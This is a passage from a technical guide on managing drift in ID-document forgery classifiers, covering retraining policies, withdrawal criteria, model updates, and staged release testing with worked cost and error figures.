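The omission is just as serious in Incident A. Reviewing the 60 rejected customers costs the bank 180 euros a day, while refusing them without review costs it nothing at first. But those customers have genuine licences, and they may all have recently passed their driving test or moved house. Similarly, a hospital cannot accept a missed cancer to save a few minutes of a radiologist's time.

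A team choosing between restriction, retraining and withdrawal can first rule out any option that would break the law or cause more harm than the team has agreed to tolerate, then choose the cheapest of those that remain.

### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Restricting the model also makes retraining less urgent. Suppose retraining and testing cost 50,000 euros, and the new model would accept only 1 of the 20 daily forgeries in Incident B. Without a restriction, the 16 accepted forgeries cost 32,000 euros a day, so retraining would save 30,000 euros a day and pay for itself in two days. If reviewers check every accepted licence, the daily cost falls to 4,940 euros, of which 1,740 is for reviews and 3,200 is for forgeries the reviewers miss. Retraining would then save 2,940 euros a day and take 17 days to pay for itself. If the forgers are likely to stop sooner, keeping the restriction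 may be cheaper.

Many teams retrain at fixed intervals. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared this policy with two that respond to alarms, in 3,933 simulated runs. One alarm policy retrained when the recent error rate passed a limit. The other used ADWIN, a test that compares the error in older and newer parts of a window. Labelled examples arrived one at a time, and the correct relationship between inputs and labels changed partway through. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and the old model stayed in use while the new one was being prepared.

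The table shows average accuracy after the change on artificial data, for models that stay fixed between retrainings.

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Change that keeps reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did best except when the change kept reversing, where it did worse by a margin that could be due to chance. It also did best on two real datasets, one of network traffic and one of loans.

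The alarm policies lost mainly because they used their limited retrainings badly. When retraining was fast, the error limit used up every retraining on random variation before the real change happened. With slower retraining, its accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49% to 72%, because the policy could not start a new retraining while one was under way and so wasted fewer of them. ADWIN, by contrast, often missed gradual change. On a set of transactions with 3.5% fraud, which Dasari tried but left out of the main comparison, ADWIN used all its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings. The example service has an even smaller share of attacks.

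A service that retrains on a schedule will miss some retrainings if preparing a model takes longer than the interval between them. In Dasari's simulations, the service missed every second retraining when the delay was 520 steps and the interval was 500. A team that retrains monthly but needs five weeks to test each model would have the same problem.

Dasari used a simple linear model and no images, and assumed that every true label arrived immediately. Late labels would make alarms based on the error rate even slower. The strict limit on retrainings also makes false alarms more harmful than they might be under a real budget, since a manager can usually find money for an emergency. Models that learned from each labelled example as it arrived did about equally well under every policy, even without full retraining, but most document checks can't use this method because their labels arrive late.

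Scheduled retraining seems a reasonable way for a document check to handle slow changes in phones and customers. It is a poor response to a redesign or a new forgery, which can do weeks of damage before the next scheduled date. An announced redesign gives the team time to retrain before the first new cards arrive. When a redesign is unannounced, an alarm should lead to diagnosis and perhaps a restriction, and the team should retrain only after confirming the cause. Dasari suggests combining scheduled retraining with extra retraining after alarms but did not test this.

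### Retraining by expected cost

A third approach is to retrain when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) presents CARA, a method that weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of keeping a stale model. The cost of keeping a stale model rises only if drift affects the cases the model has to decide. In one experiment, CARA retrained far less often when only the data drifted than when the incoming cases drifted too.

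Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, developed a method that also forecasts how future models will perform. They divide time into periods, such as months, and try to minimise

total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods)

with α = c / (e × N), where c is the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one mistake and N the number of decisions per period. If α is 0.05, one retraining costs as much as getting an extra 5% of a period's decisions wrong.

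Their method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), works as follows:

1. Measure the error of each past model on data from its own period and later ones.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts a model's error from when it was trained, how old it is and how far the data have shifted.
3. Use the predictions, with their uncertainty, to estimate the total future cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model.
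4. For each option, find the cost that it has only a 5% chance of exceeding, and retrain if that figure is lower for retraining.

The fourth step protects against unlucky outcomes instead of comparing averages. In a separate experiment, taking uncertainty into account improved the results.

Regol and colleagues tested UPF on seven datasets at a range of retraining costs. UPF had the lowest overall cost on six of them, and CARA was slightly better on the seventh, a flight-delay dataset. On the only image dataset, which contained wildlife photographs, UPF's combined cost score was 3.05, compared with 3.74 for the best rival and 2.50 for a schedule chosen with perfect knowledge of the future. That result comes from only three trials.

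On electricity price data, UPF retrained more often when the retraining cost was lower. With a high retraining cost (α = 0.9), it retrained 0.1 times on average, while ADWIN retrained once and had a total cost about a fifth higher. With a low retraining cost (α = 0.1), UPF retrained 2.5 times and reached 75% accuracy. That was still too few, since a schedule chosen with perfect foresight would have retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%.

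They also prove a limit that a team can calculate without the forecaster. Let T be the number of periods ahead, and let L be the largest difference in error between two models trained one period apart and tested on the same data. The best schedule then contains at most

T − √(α / L)

retrainings. For a year of monthly periods with α = 0.09 and L = 0.001, the limit is 12 − 9.5, or two retrainings. If α were 0.15, the result would be negative and the team should not retrain at all. The limit is of little use after a redesign, because a model that knows the new licence could have a much lower error than one trained a month earlier, which makes L large.

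UPF would be hard to use on fraud. It needs labelled data for every period and a history of earlier models, which covered seven periods in the main experiments. Its forecasts assume that past changes in performance help predict future ones, but forgers may change methods without warning. It also assigns the same cost to every mistake, although an accepted forgery and a wrongly rejected customer cost the example service very different amounts. A team can use UPF's cost comparison without relying on its forecasts, and use the average cost per image instead of the error rate.

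### Conditions for withdrawal and return

During an incident, the people who built a model may be reluctant to turn it off, and managers may dislike the queue that follows. The team should therefore agree on the conditions for withdrawal before launch. The example service might withdraw its classifier if any of the following happens:

- Error exceeds the tolerance, and the service cannot separate the affected images or correct the error with a new threshold.
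- One incident has let in 30 extra forgeries, and a restriction has not stopped it.
- The current version fails the fixed test set, and so does every earlier version that the service can still run.
- Missing logs or labels prevent the team from finding out within two days whether a suspected rise in error is real.

Each condition needs a named person who can order the withdrawal without calling a meeting. The service also needs another way to check 20,000 images a day. Manual review would take about 180 reviewers, each checking 110 images a day, so the realistic plan is to accept fewer applications, give priority to documents with chips and ask some customers to visit a branch. A rehearsal on a quiet day would show whether the plan works. A hospital can withdraw an X-ray classifier only if it has kept enough radiologists to read the images without it.

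The conditions for return should be just as specific. The team should know the cause, and the repaired version should meet the tolerance on images like those that caused the incident. It is not enough for an indicator to go back to normal, because the forger may have paused or the affected customers may have given up. For Incident A, if the repaired version wrongly rejected none of 74 genuine images of the new licence, the team could be 95% confident that BPCER is below the 4% tolerance. With one wrong rejection, the team would need nearly 120 images. For Incident B, if it accepted none of 59 independent examples of the new forgery, the team could be equally confident that APCER for that method is below 5%.

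A restriction can supply this evidence. While reviewers decide on every image of the licence, the team can run both the old and repaired models on the same images without affecting the outcome. The reviewers' verdicts cover both the images the models would have accepted and those they would have rejected, so the team can estimate both error rates. Any forgeries the reviewers miss will make the APCER estimate too low.

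Every restriction should have an end date, when someone must renew it, lift it or withdraw the model. Otherwise the service may keep paying for reviews long after forgers have changed methods.

### Documented cases

No well-documented case is known of an operator withdrawing an image classifier because monitoring showed that its performance had fallen. Companies have little reason to publish such cases, so some may have gone unreported. The closest public records are of medical device recalls, which can mean either removing a product or correcting it.

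Chen, Teng and colleagues sorted 162 US recalls of AI devices by stated root cause in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. Software design accounted for 68, and manufacturers were still investigating 37. No category is specifically for changes in the incoming data. The nearest is probably "software in the use environment", which accounts for 93 recalls among all types of device but none among AI devices. The recalls under "software design" could still include a classifier that failed after a scanner update, so the figures do not show that such changes are harmless.

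Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, some of them several times. Of the 182 recall events, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors and 79 came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. Many of these devices may therefore have been faulty from the start rather than getting worse in use. Lee and colleagues do not report who noticed each error or how long it had lasted.

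The Scottish mammograms provide much better evidence of a sudden change in performance. But the researchers found the change in old images, by checking the software version stored with each one, and Mia had not been used to make decisions about those women. So there was nothing to withdraw, and the case shows only how long such a change could go unnoticed if nobody compared callback rates by software version.

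The closest case of an actual suspension involves face recognition, which matches faces in live video against a watchlist. Essex Police last used its system on 26 August 2025. The system was already suspended when the UK's data protection regulator audited the force that November, and the public learned of this when the regulator published the audit in March 2026. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the force had identified possible problems with accuracy and bias, but that it was unclear what prompted the decision.

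University of Cambridge researchers had tested the system with paid actors as part of work done between January and June 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at the threshold in use. The National Physical Laboratory later measured 89% with the same supplier's software. The two tests used different conditions, so the gap doesn't show that performance changed over time. Campaigners had also noticed that the force took a planned threshold of 0.6 from tests of another company's algorithm, although a threshold is meaningful only for the model it was measured on.

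The force planned to resume using the system after revising its policies and updating the software, according to *BBC* (2026), the campaign group Big Brother Watch's summary of a BBC report. The summary says the suspension followed a study that found the risks, a more definite claim than the other two accounts make. None of the three gives an error rate that the system had to meet before the force could use it again.

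### The decision record

A decision record lets someone outside the team see what the team knew, what it chose and why. It should cover decisions to watch as well as to act. The example service's record for Incident B might read as follows.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Alarm | Day 2, 09:10: dense group of licence images away from all known templates |
| Versions | Model, threshold, app and image-processing software in use, with copies kept |
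| Checks for faults | Fixed test set unchanged, no new release, several phone models affected |
| Evidence of error | Ten of ten sampled images confirmed as forged; 8 forgeries in 300 accepted licences, or about 16 a day |
| Unknown | Whether the same source imitates other documents |
| Decision | From 14:00, reviewers check every accepted image of the licence |
| Options rejected | New threshold: about 280 honest customers rejected a day to stop half the forgeries. Withdrawal: no sign of error in other segments |
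| Cost | About €1,740 a day, against €28,800 of loss prevented |
| Duties and harm | Compliance officer informed; earlier accepted licences under review; customers wait longer |
| Person responsible | Head of fraud operations, with a named deputy |
| End of restriction | A repaired model accepts none of 59 independent test forgeries and keeps BPCER below 4% |
| Next review | Day 9 |

The team should complete the record when it makes the decision and add later findings as new, dated entries. An auditor can then distinguish a poor decision from a reasonable one that turned out badly. For example, if the audit on day 9 finds the same forgeries on a second country's licence, the original "unknown" entry should stay unchanged.

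## Retraining the model and releasing the new version

Once a team decides to retrain the model, it has to collect examples, choose how much of the network to change, and test the new version on both the affected images and everything else. Reviewers should keep checking the affected licence until the release is complete.

### Collecting and labelling examples

The old model's own decisions are the easiest labels to get but the worst to train on, because a new model that learned them perfectly would repeat every mistake. In Incident A, these labels would mark 60 of each day's 200 redesigned licences as attacks. In Incident B, a month's labels would mark 480 of the 600 new forgeries as genuine.

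The team should retrain the model using the verdicts that reviewers give on every image of the licence during the restriction. If it used labels for rejected images alone, the training set would lack ordinary genuine cards and the forgeries that got through.

As in an audit, the team should count the number of different cards rather than the number of photographs. In Incident A, the team receives enough genuine licences with the new design within a few days. Forgeries of the new design may not exist yet, so the team has to make its own by printing specimens, displaying specimens on screens and altering portraits.

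Staff can also generate images of forgeries by computer. Benalcazar and colleagues, as summarised by Das and colleagues, compared several generators and found that two produced the most useful training images. One copies the texture of real prints and screens onto clean images. The other, CycleGAN, is a network that learns to convert one kind of image into another without matched pairs. If only the forgeries are generated, the classifier can learn to detect traces of the generator instead of signs of fraud. To prevent this, staff should include generated images in both the genuine and forged classes, and photograph real cards and forgeries with the same phones and app.

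### Adding class prototypes

A prototypical network classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the average embedding of each class. With f(x) for the embedding of image x and S_k for the labelled examples of class k, the average, or prototype, is

c_k = (1/|S_k|) × Σ f(x) over all x in S_k

The probability that a new image belongs to class k depends on its distance d from each prototype:

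p(k | x) = exp(−d(f(x), c_k)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(f(x), cⱼ))

Suppose each embedding has two numbers. Three genuine cards at (4, 1), (5, 2) and (6, 0) average to a prototype of (5, 1). Three forgeries at (1, 3), (2, 5) and (0, 4) average to a prototype of (1, 4). A new image at (4, 2) is 1.41 from the genuine prototype and 3.61 from the forgery prototype, which gives it a 90% probability of being genuine.

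Adding a template can be as simple as averaging the embeddings of its labelled examples to form a prototype, without changing the network. Each template should have its own prototypes, since an average over several designs may resemble none of them.

In *Few-Shot Learning*, Rocamora, Espín and Tapia (2024) trained such a network on cards from Spain and Chile. They then repeated the training with five identities from one new country and used five more for validation. They tested only screen displays. The table shows the EER for each country.

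| Training cards | Spain | Chile | Costa Rica | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Chile | 6.54% | 0.97% | 19.52% | 14.64% |
| With five Costa Rican identities | 8.16% | 1.74% | 5.32% | 14.55% |
| With five Argentine identities | 7.76% | 2.30% | 24.12% | 2.11% |

Adding five identities from one new country to the training set greatly improved results for that country, but results for the other new country stayed the same or got worse. Rocamora and colleagues call the 24.12% for Costa Rica "still competitive", which is hard to accept because, at 1% APCER, that model rejected 96% of genuine Costa Rican cards, up from 70% before the Argentine cards were added.

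The good results also call for caution. All the cards were homemade, and the "genuine" ones were printed on plastic with invented details. The published counts suggest that each new country's test used only five further identities. The network's weights also changed, so the experiment doesn't show how well new prototypes work with a frozen network.

The same three researchers later worked with real government cards, starting with Chile's and extending the model to Honduras, Nicaragua and El Salvador with 50 identities from each new country. This study produced the average EER of 3.10% given earlier, which Das and colleagues say is close to that of models with full training data. They also say that prints were easier to detect than screens. The test covered only these two attacks, so it did not measure detection of altered portraits or injected files. Facephi, which employs two of the three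 researchers, describes the 50 as "samples" rather than identities. The difference matters to a team planning a collection, because one identity can supply dozens of images.

For Incident A, 50 identities would arrive in about six hours. A redesign of one country's document may also be a smaller change than a document from a new country, though neither study tested that.

### Updating the last layer or the whole network

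Another option is to freeze the network and refit only its last layer on old and new images. This takes minutes, but the new layer can use only what the embedding already contains. If the filters do not respond to the trait that distinguishes Incident B's forgeries from genuine documents, no last-layer weights can detect it. Full retraining can change the filters, but it needs more images and can change the results for every template.

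*Can Foundation Models Generalise the Presentation Attack Detection Capabilities on ID Cards?* (Tapia and Busch, 2025) compares full training with training only a small added part of the model. On about 41,000 images of Chilean ID cards, a small Swin transformer had an equal error rate (EER) of 5.45% after full training and 16.56% when only the added part was trained. DINOv2 reached 6.33% with its own weights frozen, so a good frozen embedding can come close to full training.

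The frozen models did worse on attacks missing from their training data. The largest DINOv2's EER of 4.33%, mentioned earlier, was for pasted alterations, after its output layer was trained on genuine cards, prints and screens. When prints or screens were left out of training instead, its EER was 15% to 16%. An extra trained layer improved the smallest DINOv2's results on pasted alterations but raised the largest one's EER from 4.33% to 23.73%.

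PADCore, a 2026 method from Pahor, Peer and colleagues, in *Less Learning, More Detection*, keeps the foundation model frozen and examines the card in pieces:

1. Cut the image into small squares, for example 64 by 64 pixels, and enlarge each one to the size the network expects.
2. Compute an embedding for each square, combining features from three depths of the network.
3. For each class (genuine, print, screen and composite), group the embeddings and keep up to 10,000 group averages.
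4. Fit a linear classifier that separates the classes as widely as possible relative to the spread within each.
5. Average the results for all squares to get a score for the card.

Cutting the card image into pieces preserves fine texture that shrinking the whole image would remove. Refitting took less than four minutes in every configuration, nearly all of it spent computing embeddings. FakeIDet2, an earlier method that trains additional layers on top of DINOv2, took between one and eight hours on a slower graphics card. The table compares the two methods' EERs after training on Spanish documents.

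| Test | PADCore | FakeIDet2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish documents, all attack types in training | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| Spanish prints, no prints in training | 33.8% | 6.8% |
| Replica Korean cards | 4.7% | 14.5% |
| Mock documents from ten designs | 18.1% | 9.6% |

PADCore is better when its training data includes examples of the attack, but can be much worse when it doesn't. Pahor and colleagues think unfamiliar prints are classified as genuine because they resemble real cards more than they resemble screens or pasted edits. Both methods were close to guessing on composites when the training data included none. The Spanish collection has only 47 documents, about nine of them for testing, so the first two rows are rough estimates.

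The short refitting time helps a service once investigators have confirmed examples of a new forgery, but the service still has to search for those examples.

### Combining the old network with a foundation model

If two models make different mistakes, averaging their scores can correct some of them. In this invented example, no threshold on either model's scores separates the genuine cards from the forgeries, but a threshold of 0.55 on the average score does.

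| Image | Old network | Foundation model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine card, new template | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Genuine card, blurred | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Forgery, new method | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.475 |
| Forgery, old method | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Tapia and Busch averaged the scores of DINOv2 and DenseNet121, a conventional convolutional network. On IDNet, a public collection of computer-generated documents, averaging lowered the equal error rate (EER) from 27.86% for DINOv2 alone to 8.25%.

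The size of that gain is doubtful. The table lists an equal error rate (EER) of 15.65% for DenseNet121 alone, but the model's figures there are identical to its results on the Chilean cards, and elsewhere the paper gives its EER on IDNet as 37.24%. The combined result is also inconsistent. Both error rates are 8.25% at the same threshold, so loosening the model until it accepts 10% of attacks should make it reject no more than 8.25% of genuine cards, but the table gives 18.25%.

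IDNet is also a weak guide to performance on real cards. Its "genuine" images are synthetic, and Tapia and Busch say this confuses the classifiers because the attacks are made with similar techniques. Every network they fully trained on IDNet had an EER below 1%, so the collection is easy for a model trained on it. Combining models is reasonable, but a team should measure the gain on its own cards.

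| Option | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Add prototypes | A new template with few examples | The embedding may not separate its forgeries |
| Refit the last layer | Familiar traces on new cards | It cannot learn a new trace |
| Retrain everything | A forgery the embedding cannot separate | Errors can rise on old templates |
| Combine two models | Models with different mistakes | Both may miss the same forgery, and each image costs more to process |

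A quick experiment can help with the choice. The team fits a small classifier to the existing embeddings of genuine licences and confirmed forgeries, then tests it on other cards. If it separates the genuine cards from the forgeries well, a new last layer is probably enough.

### Forgetting old templates

Training a network on new images can worsen its results on old ones, a problem called forgetting. The network uses the same weights for all templates, so a change that improves results on one card can worsen them on another.

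The simplified classifier from earlier used z = 2a + 2b − 1, where a is 1 if the licence has the old template's green background and b is 1 if there are no printer bands. Suppose the team retrains it on a set where nearly all the genuine licences have the new template and all the forgeries imitate the old one. The green background is now associated with fraud, so training might produce z = −a + 3b − 1. A genuine new licence then scores 0.88 and passes the 0.8 threshold, but a genuine old licence, which used to score 0.95, scores 0.73 and fails.

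Including old genuine cards in the training set reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Rocamora and colleagues kept all 19,696 Spanish and Chilean training images when they added Costa Rica, and the EER still rose for both countries. That part of the test had about 21 identities, so some of the rise could be due to chance.

A model can also suddenly get worse after several good updates. *Detection and Continual Learning of Novel Face Presentation Attacks* (2021) compared four ways of updating a face check over eight successive tasks. With one of them, APCER fell from 62% at the first task to 14% at the seventh, then rose to 35% at the eighth. A team that had stopped testing before the eighth task would have missed the rise.

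The training set should contain genuine and forged examples of every template still in use, including those that are rarely submitted, because old licences can remain valid for years after a redesign.

### Keeping the test images separate

Test images that share a source with the training images can make a poor model look excellent. In *Synthetic dataset of ID and Travel Document* (2024), EfficientNet, a convolutional network, classified 99.4% of document images correctly when its training data included the same nationalities, but 59.3% when it did not.

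The team should put all photographs of a cardholder's cards in either the training set or the test set, because a random split can put pictures of the same card in both. It should also reserve forgeries from some printers, screens and forgers for testing, to check whether the model recognises the method of forgery or only one person's equipment.

The genuine and attack images in a test also need to come from the same range of sources. In PADCore's tests on Korean cards and mock documents, the attacks came from the new collections but the genuine images came from the Spanish one. FakeIDet2's developers had tested it the same way, so the comparison is fair, but neither model was tested on unfamiliar genuine cards. The 4.7% on Korean cards therefore doesn't show how PADCore would handle Incident A.

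### Comparing both models on the same images

The release test should report BPCER for each template and APCER for each type of fraud. The team should set limits for these rates before seeing the results. The test should run each model at the threshold it would use in service. Otherwise, a new model could seem to fix Incident A only because it accepts more submissions, both genuine and fraudulent.

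Running both models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because neither model gets an easier sample. The following results for the example service are invented.

| Test images | Number | Both wrong | Only old wrong | Only new wrong | Old error | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, new template | 400 | 8 | 112 | 4 | 30% | 3% |
| Genuine, old template | 1,000 | 14 | 6 | 24 | 2% | 3.8% |
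| Screen displays of the licence | 300 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 5% | 4% |

McNemar's test compares two models using only the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong, since the rest don't affect the difference between them. On the old template, there are 30 such images, and the new model is wrong on 24 of them. If the models were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the wrong one on each image, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.14% of the time. The decline is therefore probably real.

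The change in the error rate is (24 − 6)/1,000, or 1.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 2.9. With two separate samples of 1,000, the interval would be about 0.3 to 3.3. Chance could easily explain the 8 to 5 split for the screen displays. These calculations assume that each image shows a different card.

The new model would wrongly reject holders of the old card almost twice as often as before, and their true BPCER could be above the 4% tolerance. Pooling the genuine images would hide this problem, since the overall rejection rate falls from 10% to 3.6%. The model would also look like a clear success in daily traffic, where it would wrongly reject about 21 holders of the licence instead of 68.

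The team could add more old licences to the training set and retrain the model. It could also use the new model only for the new template, which would reduce wrong rejections to about 14 a day. Using two models would require software that reliably tells the two designs apart. It would also let forgers choose which model to attack, so the team would have to test forgeries of each design against the model that would receive them.

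When 20 templates are each tested at the 5% level, at least one is likely to show a decline by chance. Testing the model on a fresh set of images for that template that were not used in training can show whether the decline is real.

### Running the new model unseen

Next, the new model scores live images without affecting any decision. This exposes it to phones, lighting and rare documents that the test set may lack, and shows whether it can process a full day's traffic in time.

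Reviewers can concentrate on the images where the two models disagree. If there are 300 of these a day, checking them would take about three reviewers.

| Disagreement | Genuine | Forged |
|---|---|---|
| Old rejects, new accepts | 205 | 15 |
| Old accepts, new rejects | 75 | 5 |

The new model would wrongly reject 130 fewer customers a day but accept 10 more forgeries, twice the usual number. The team should stop the release, even though the new model is right on 210 of the 300 images. These figures leave out forgeries that both models accept, so the random audit has to continue.

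The retrained model should run unseen for at least a week or two, so that the run covers weekends and includes enough cards of the new template. A hospital can test a retrained X-ray classifier the same way while its radiologists continue to read every image, provided it has any approval the change requires.

### A small share of traffic

The service can let the new model decide for a random 5% of customers to see how people respond to its decisions. A rejected customer may take a better photograph, and a forger may try again with another card. Testing the model without acting on its decisions cannot reveal these responses. The service should choose the model by customer rather than by image, so that someone who tries again gets the same model.

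At 5% of traffic, the new model receives about 990 genuine images and 10 attacks a day. Before the release, the team might set limits and agree to return to the old model if any of them is reached.

| Measure | Expected | Return to the old model if |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine images wrongly rejected in a day | 20 | More than 40 |
| New licences wrongly rejected in the first week, out of 70 | 2 | 7 or more |
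| Test forgeries accepted, out of 100 different cards | 5 | 10 or more |

Ten attacks a day are too few to measure APCER, so the third limit uses forgeries that staff submit. If the model's true APCER were 5%, it would reach that limit by chance about 3% of the time. If its true APCER were 15%, it would reach the limit about 94% of the time. A new forgery method needs its own limit.

The person on duty should be able to reverse the release at once, so the complete old version must be ready to run. Reviewers should keep deciding on the licence for the other 95% of customers, or a reversal would bring back the original incident. After a reversal, the team must also re-examine the customers the new model accepted.

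If the first stage goes well, the service can raise the share to 25% and then to 100%, with enough time at each stage for reviewers to settle the difficult cases.

### Resetting the baseline

The new model's scores are not comparable with the old model's. Suppose the old model accepts 5% of attacks (an APCER of 5%) at a threshold of 0.80, and the new model accepts 5% at 0.71. If the team kept the threshold at 0.80, the new model might accept only 2% of attacks but reject 5% of honest customers. The team therefore chooses the new threshold using validation images before the release test, and should not adjust it afterwards using the test images.

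What else has to change depends on how much of the network the team retrained.

| Item | New last layer only | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and calibration | Rebuild | Rebuild |
| Reference scores and their alarm limits | Rebuild | Rebuild |
| Reference embeddings | Keep, and add the new template | Recompute from stored images |
| Prototypes and similarity limits | Keep, and add the new template | Rebuild |
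| Capture quality and metadata | Keep, and add the new template | Keep, and add the new template |
| Continuous test of the error rate | Restart | Restart |
| Fixed test set | Same images, new expected results | Same images, new expected results |

In a combined model, the old network's embeddings stay valid, but the foundation model needs its own reference set. Any change to the last layer also requires rebuilding D3M's stored disagreement rates.

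The new model's scores from the unseen run can serve as the new reference, because they already cover weeks of live images. Those images need the same checks for hidden forgeries as the ones in the original baseline. If the team keeps the old model's scores as the reference, the release itself will set off alarms in every segment.

The continuous error test has to restart because the old model's mistakes can't be used to estimate the new model's error rate. The test's tolerance should stay the same. If each release raises BPCER by half a percentage point, a test on 1,000 images will usually miss the change, but after six releases BPCER will have risen from 2% to 5%. Comparing each candidate with the first approved version, as well as with the one it replaces, would reveal the rise.
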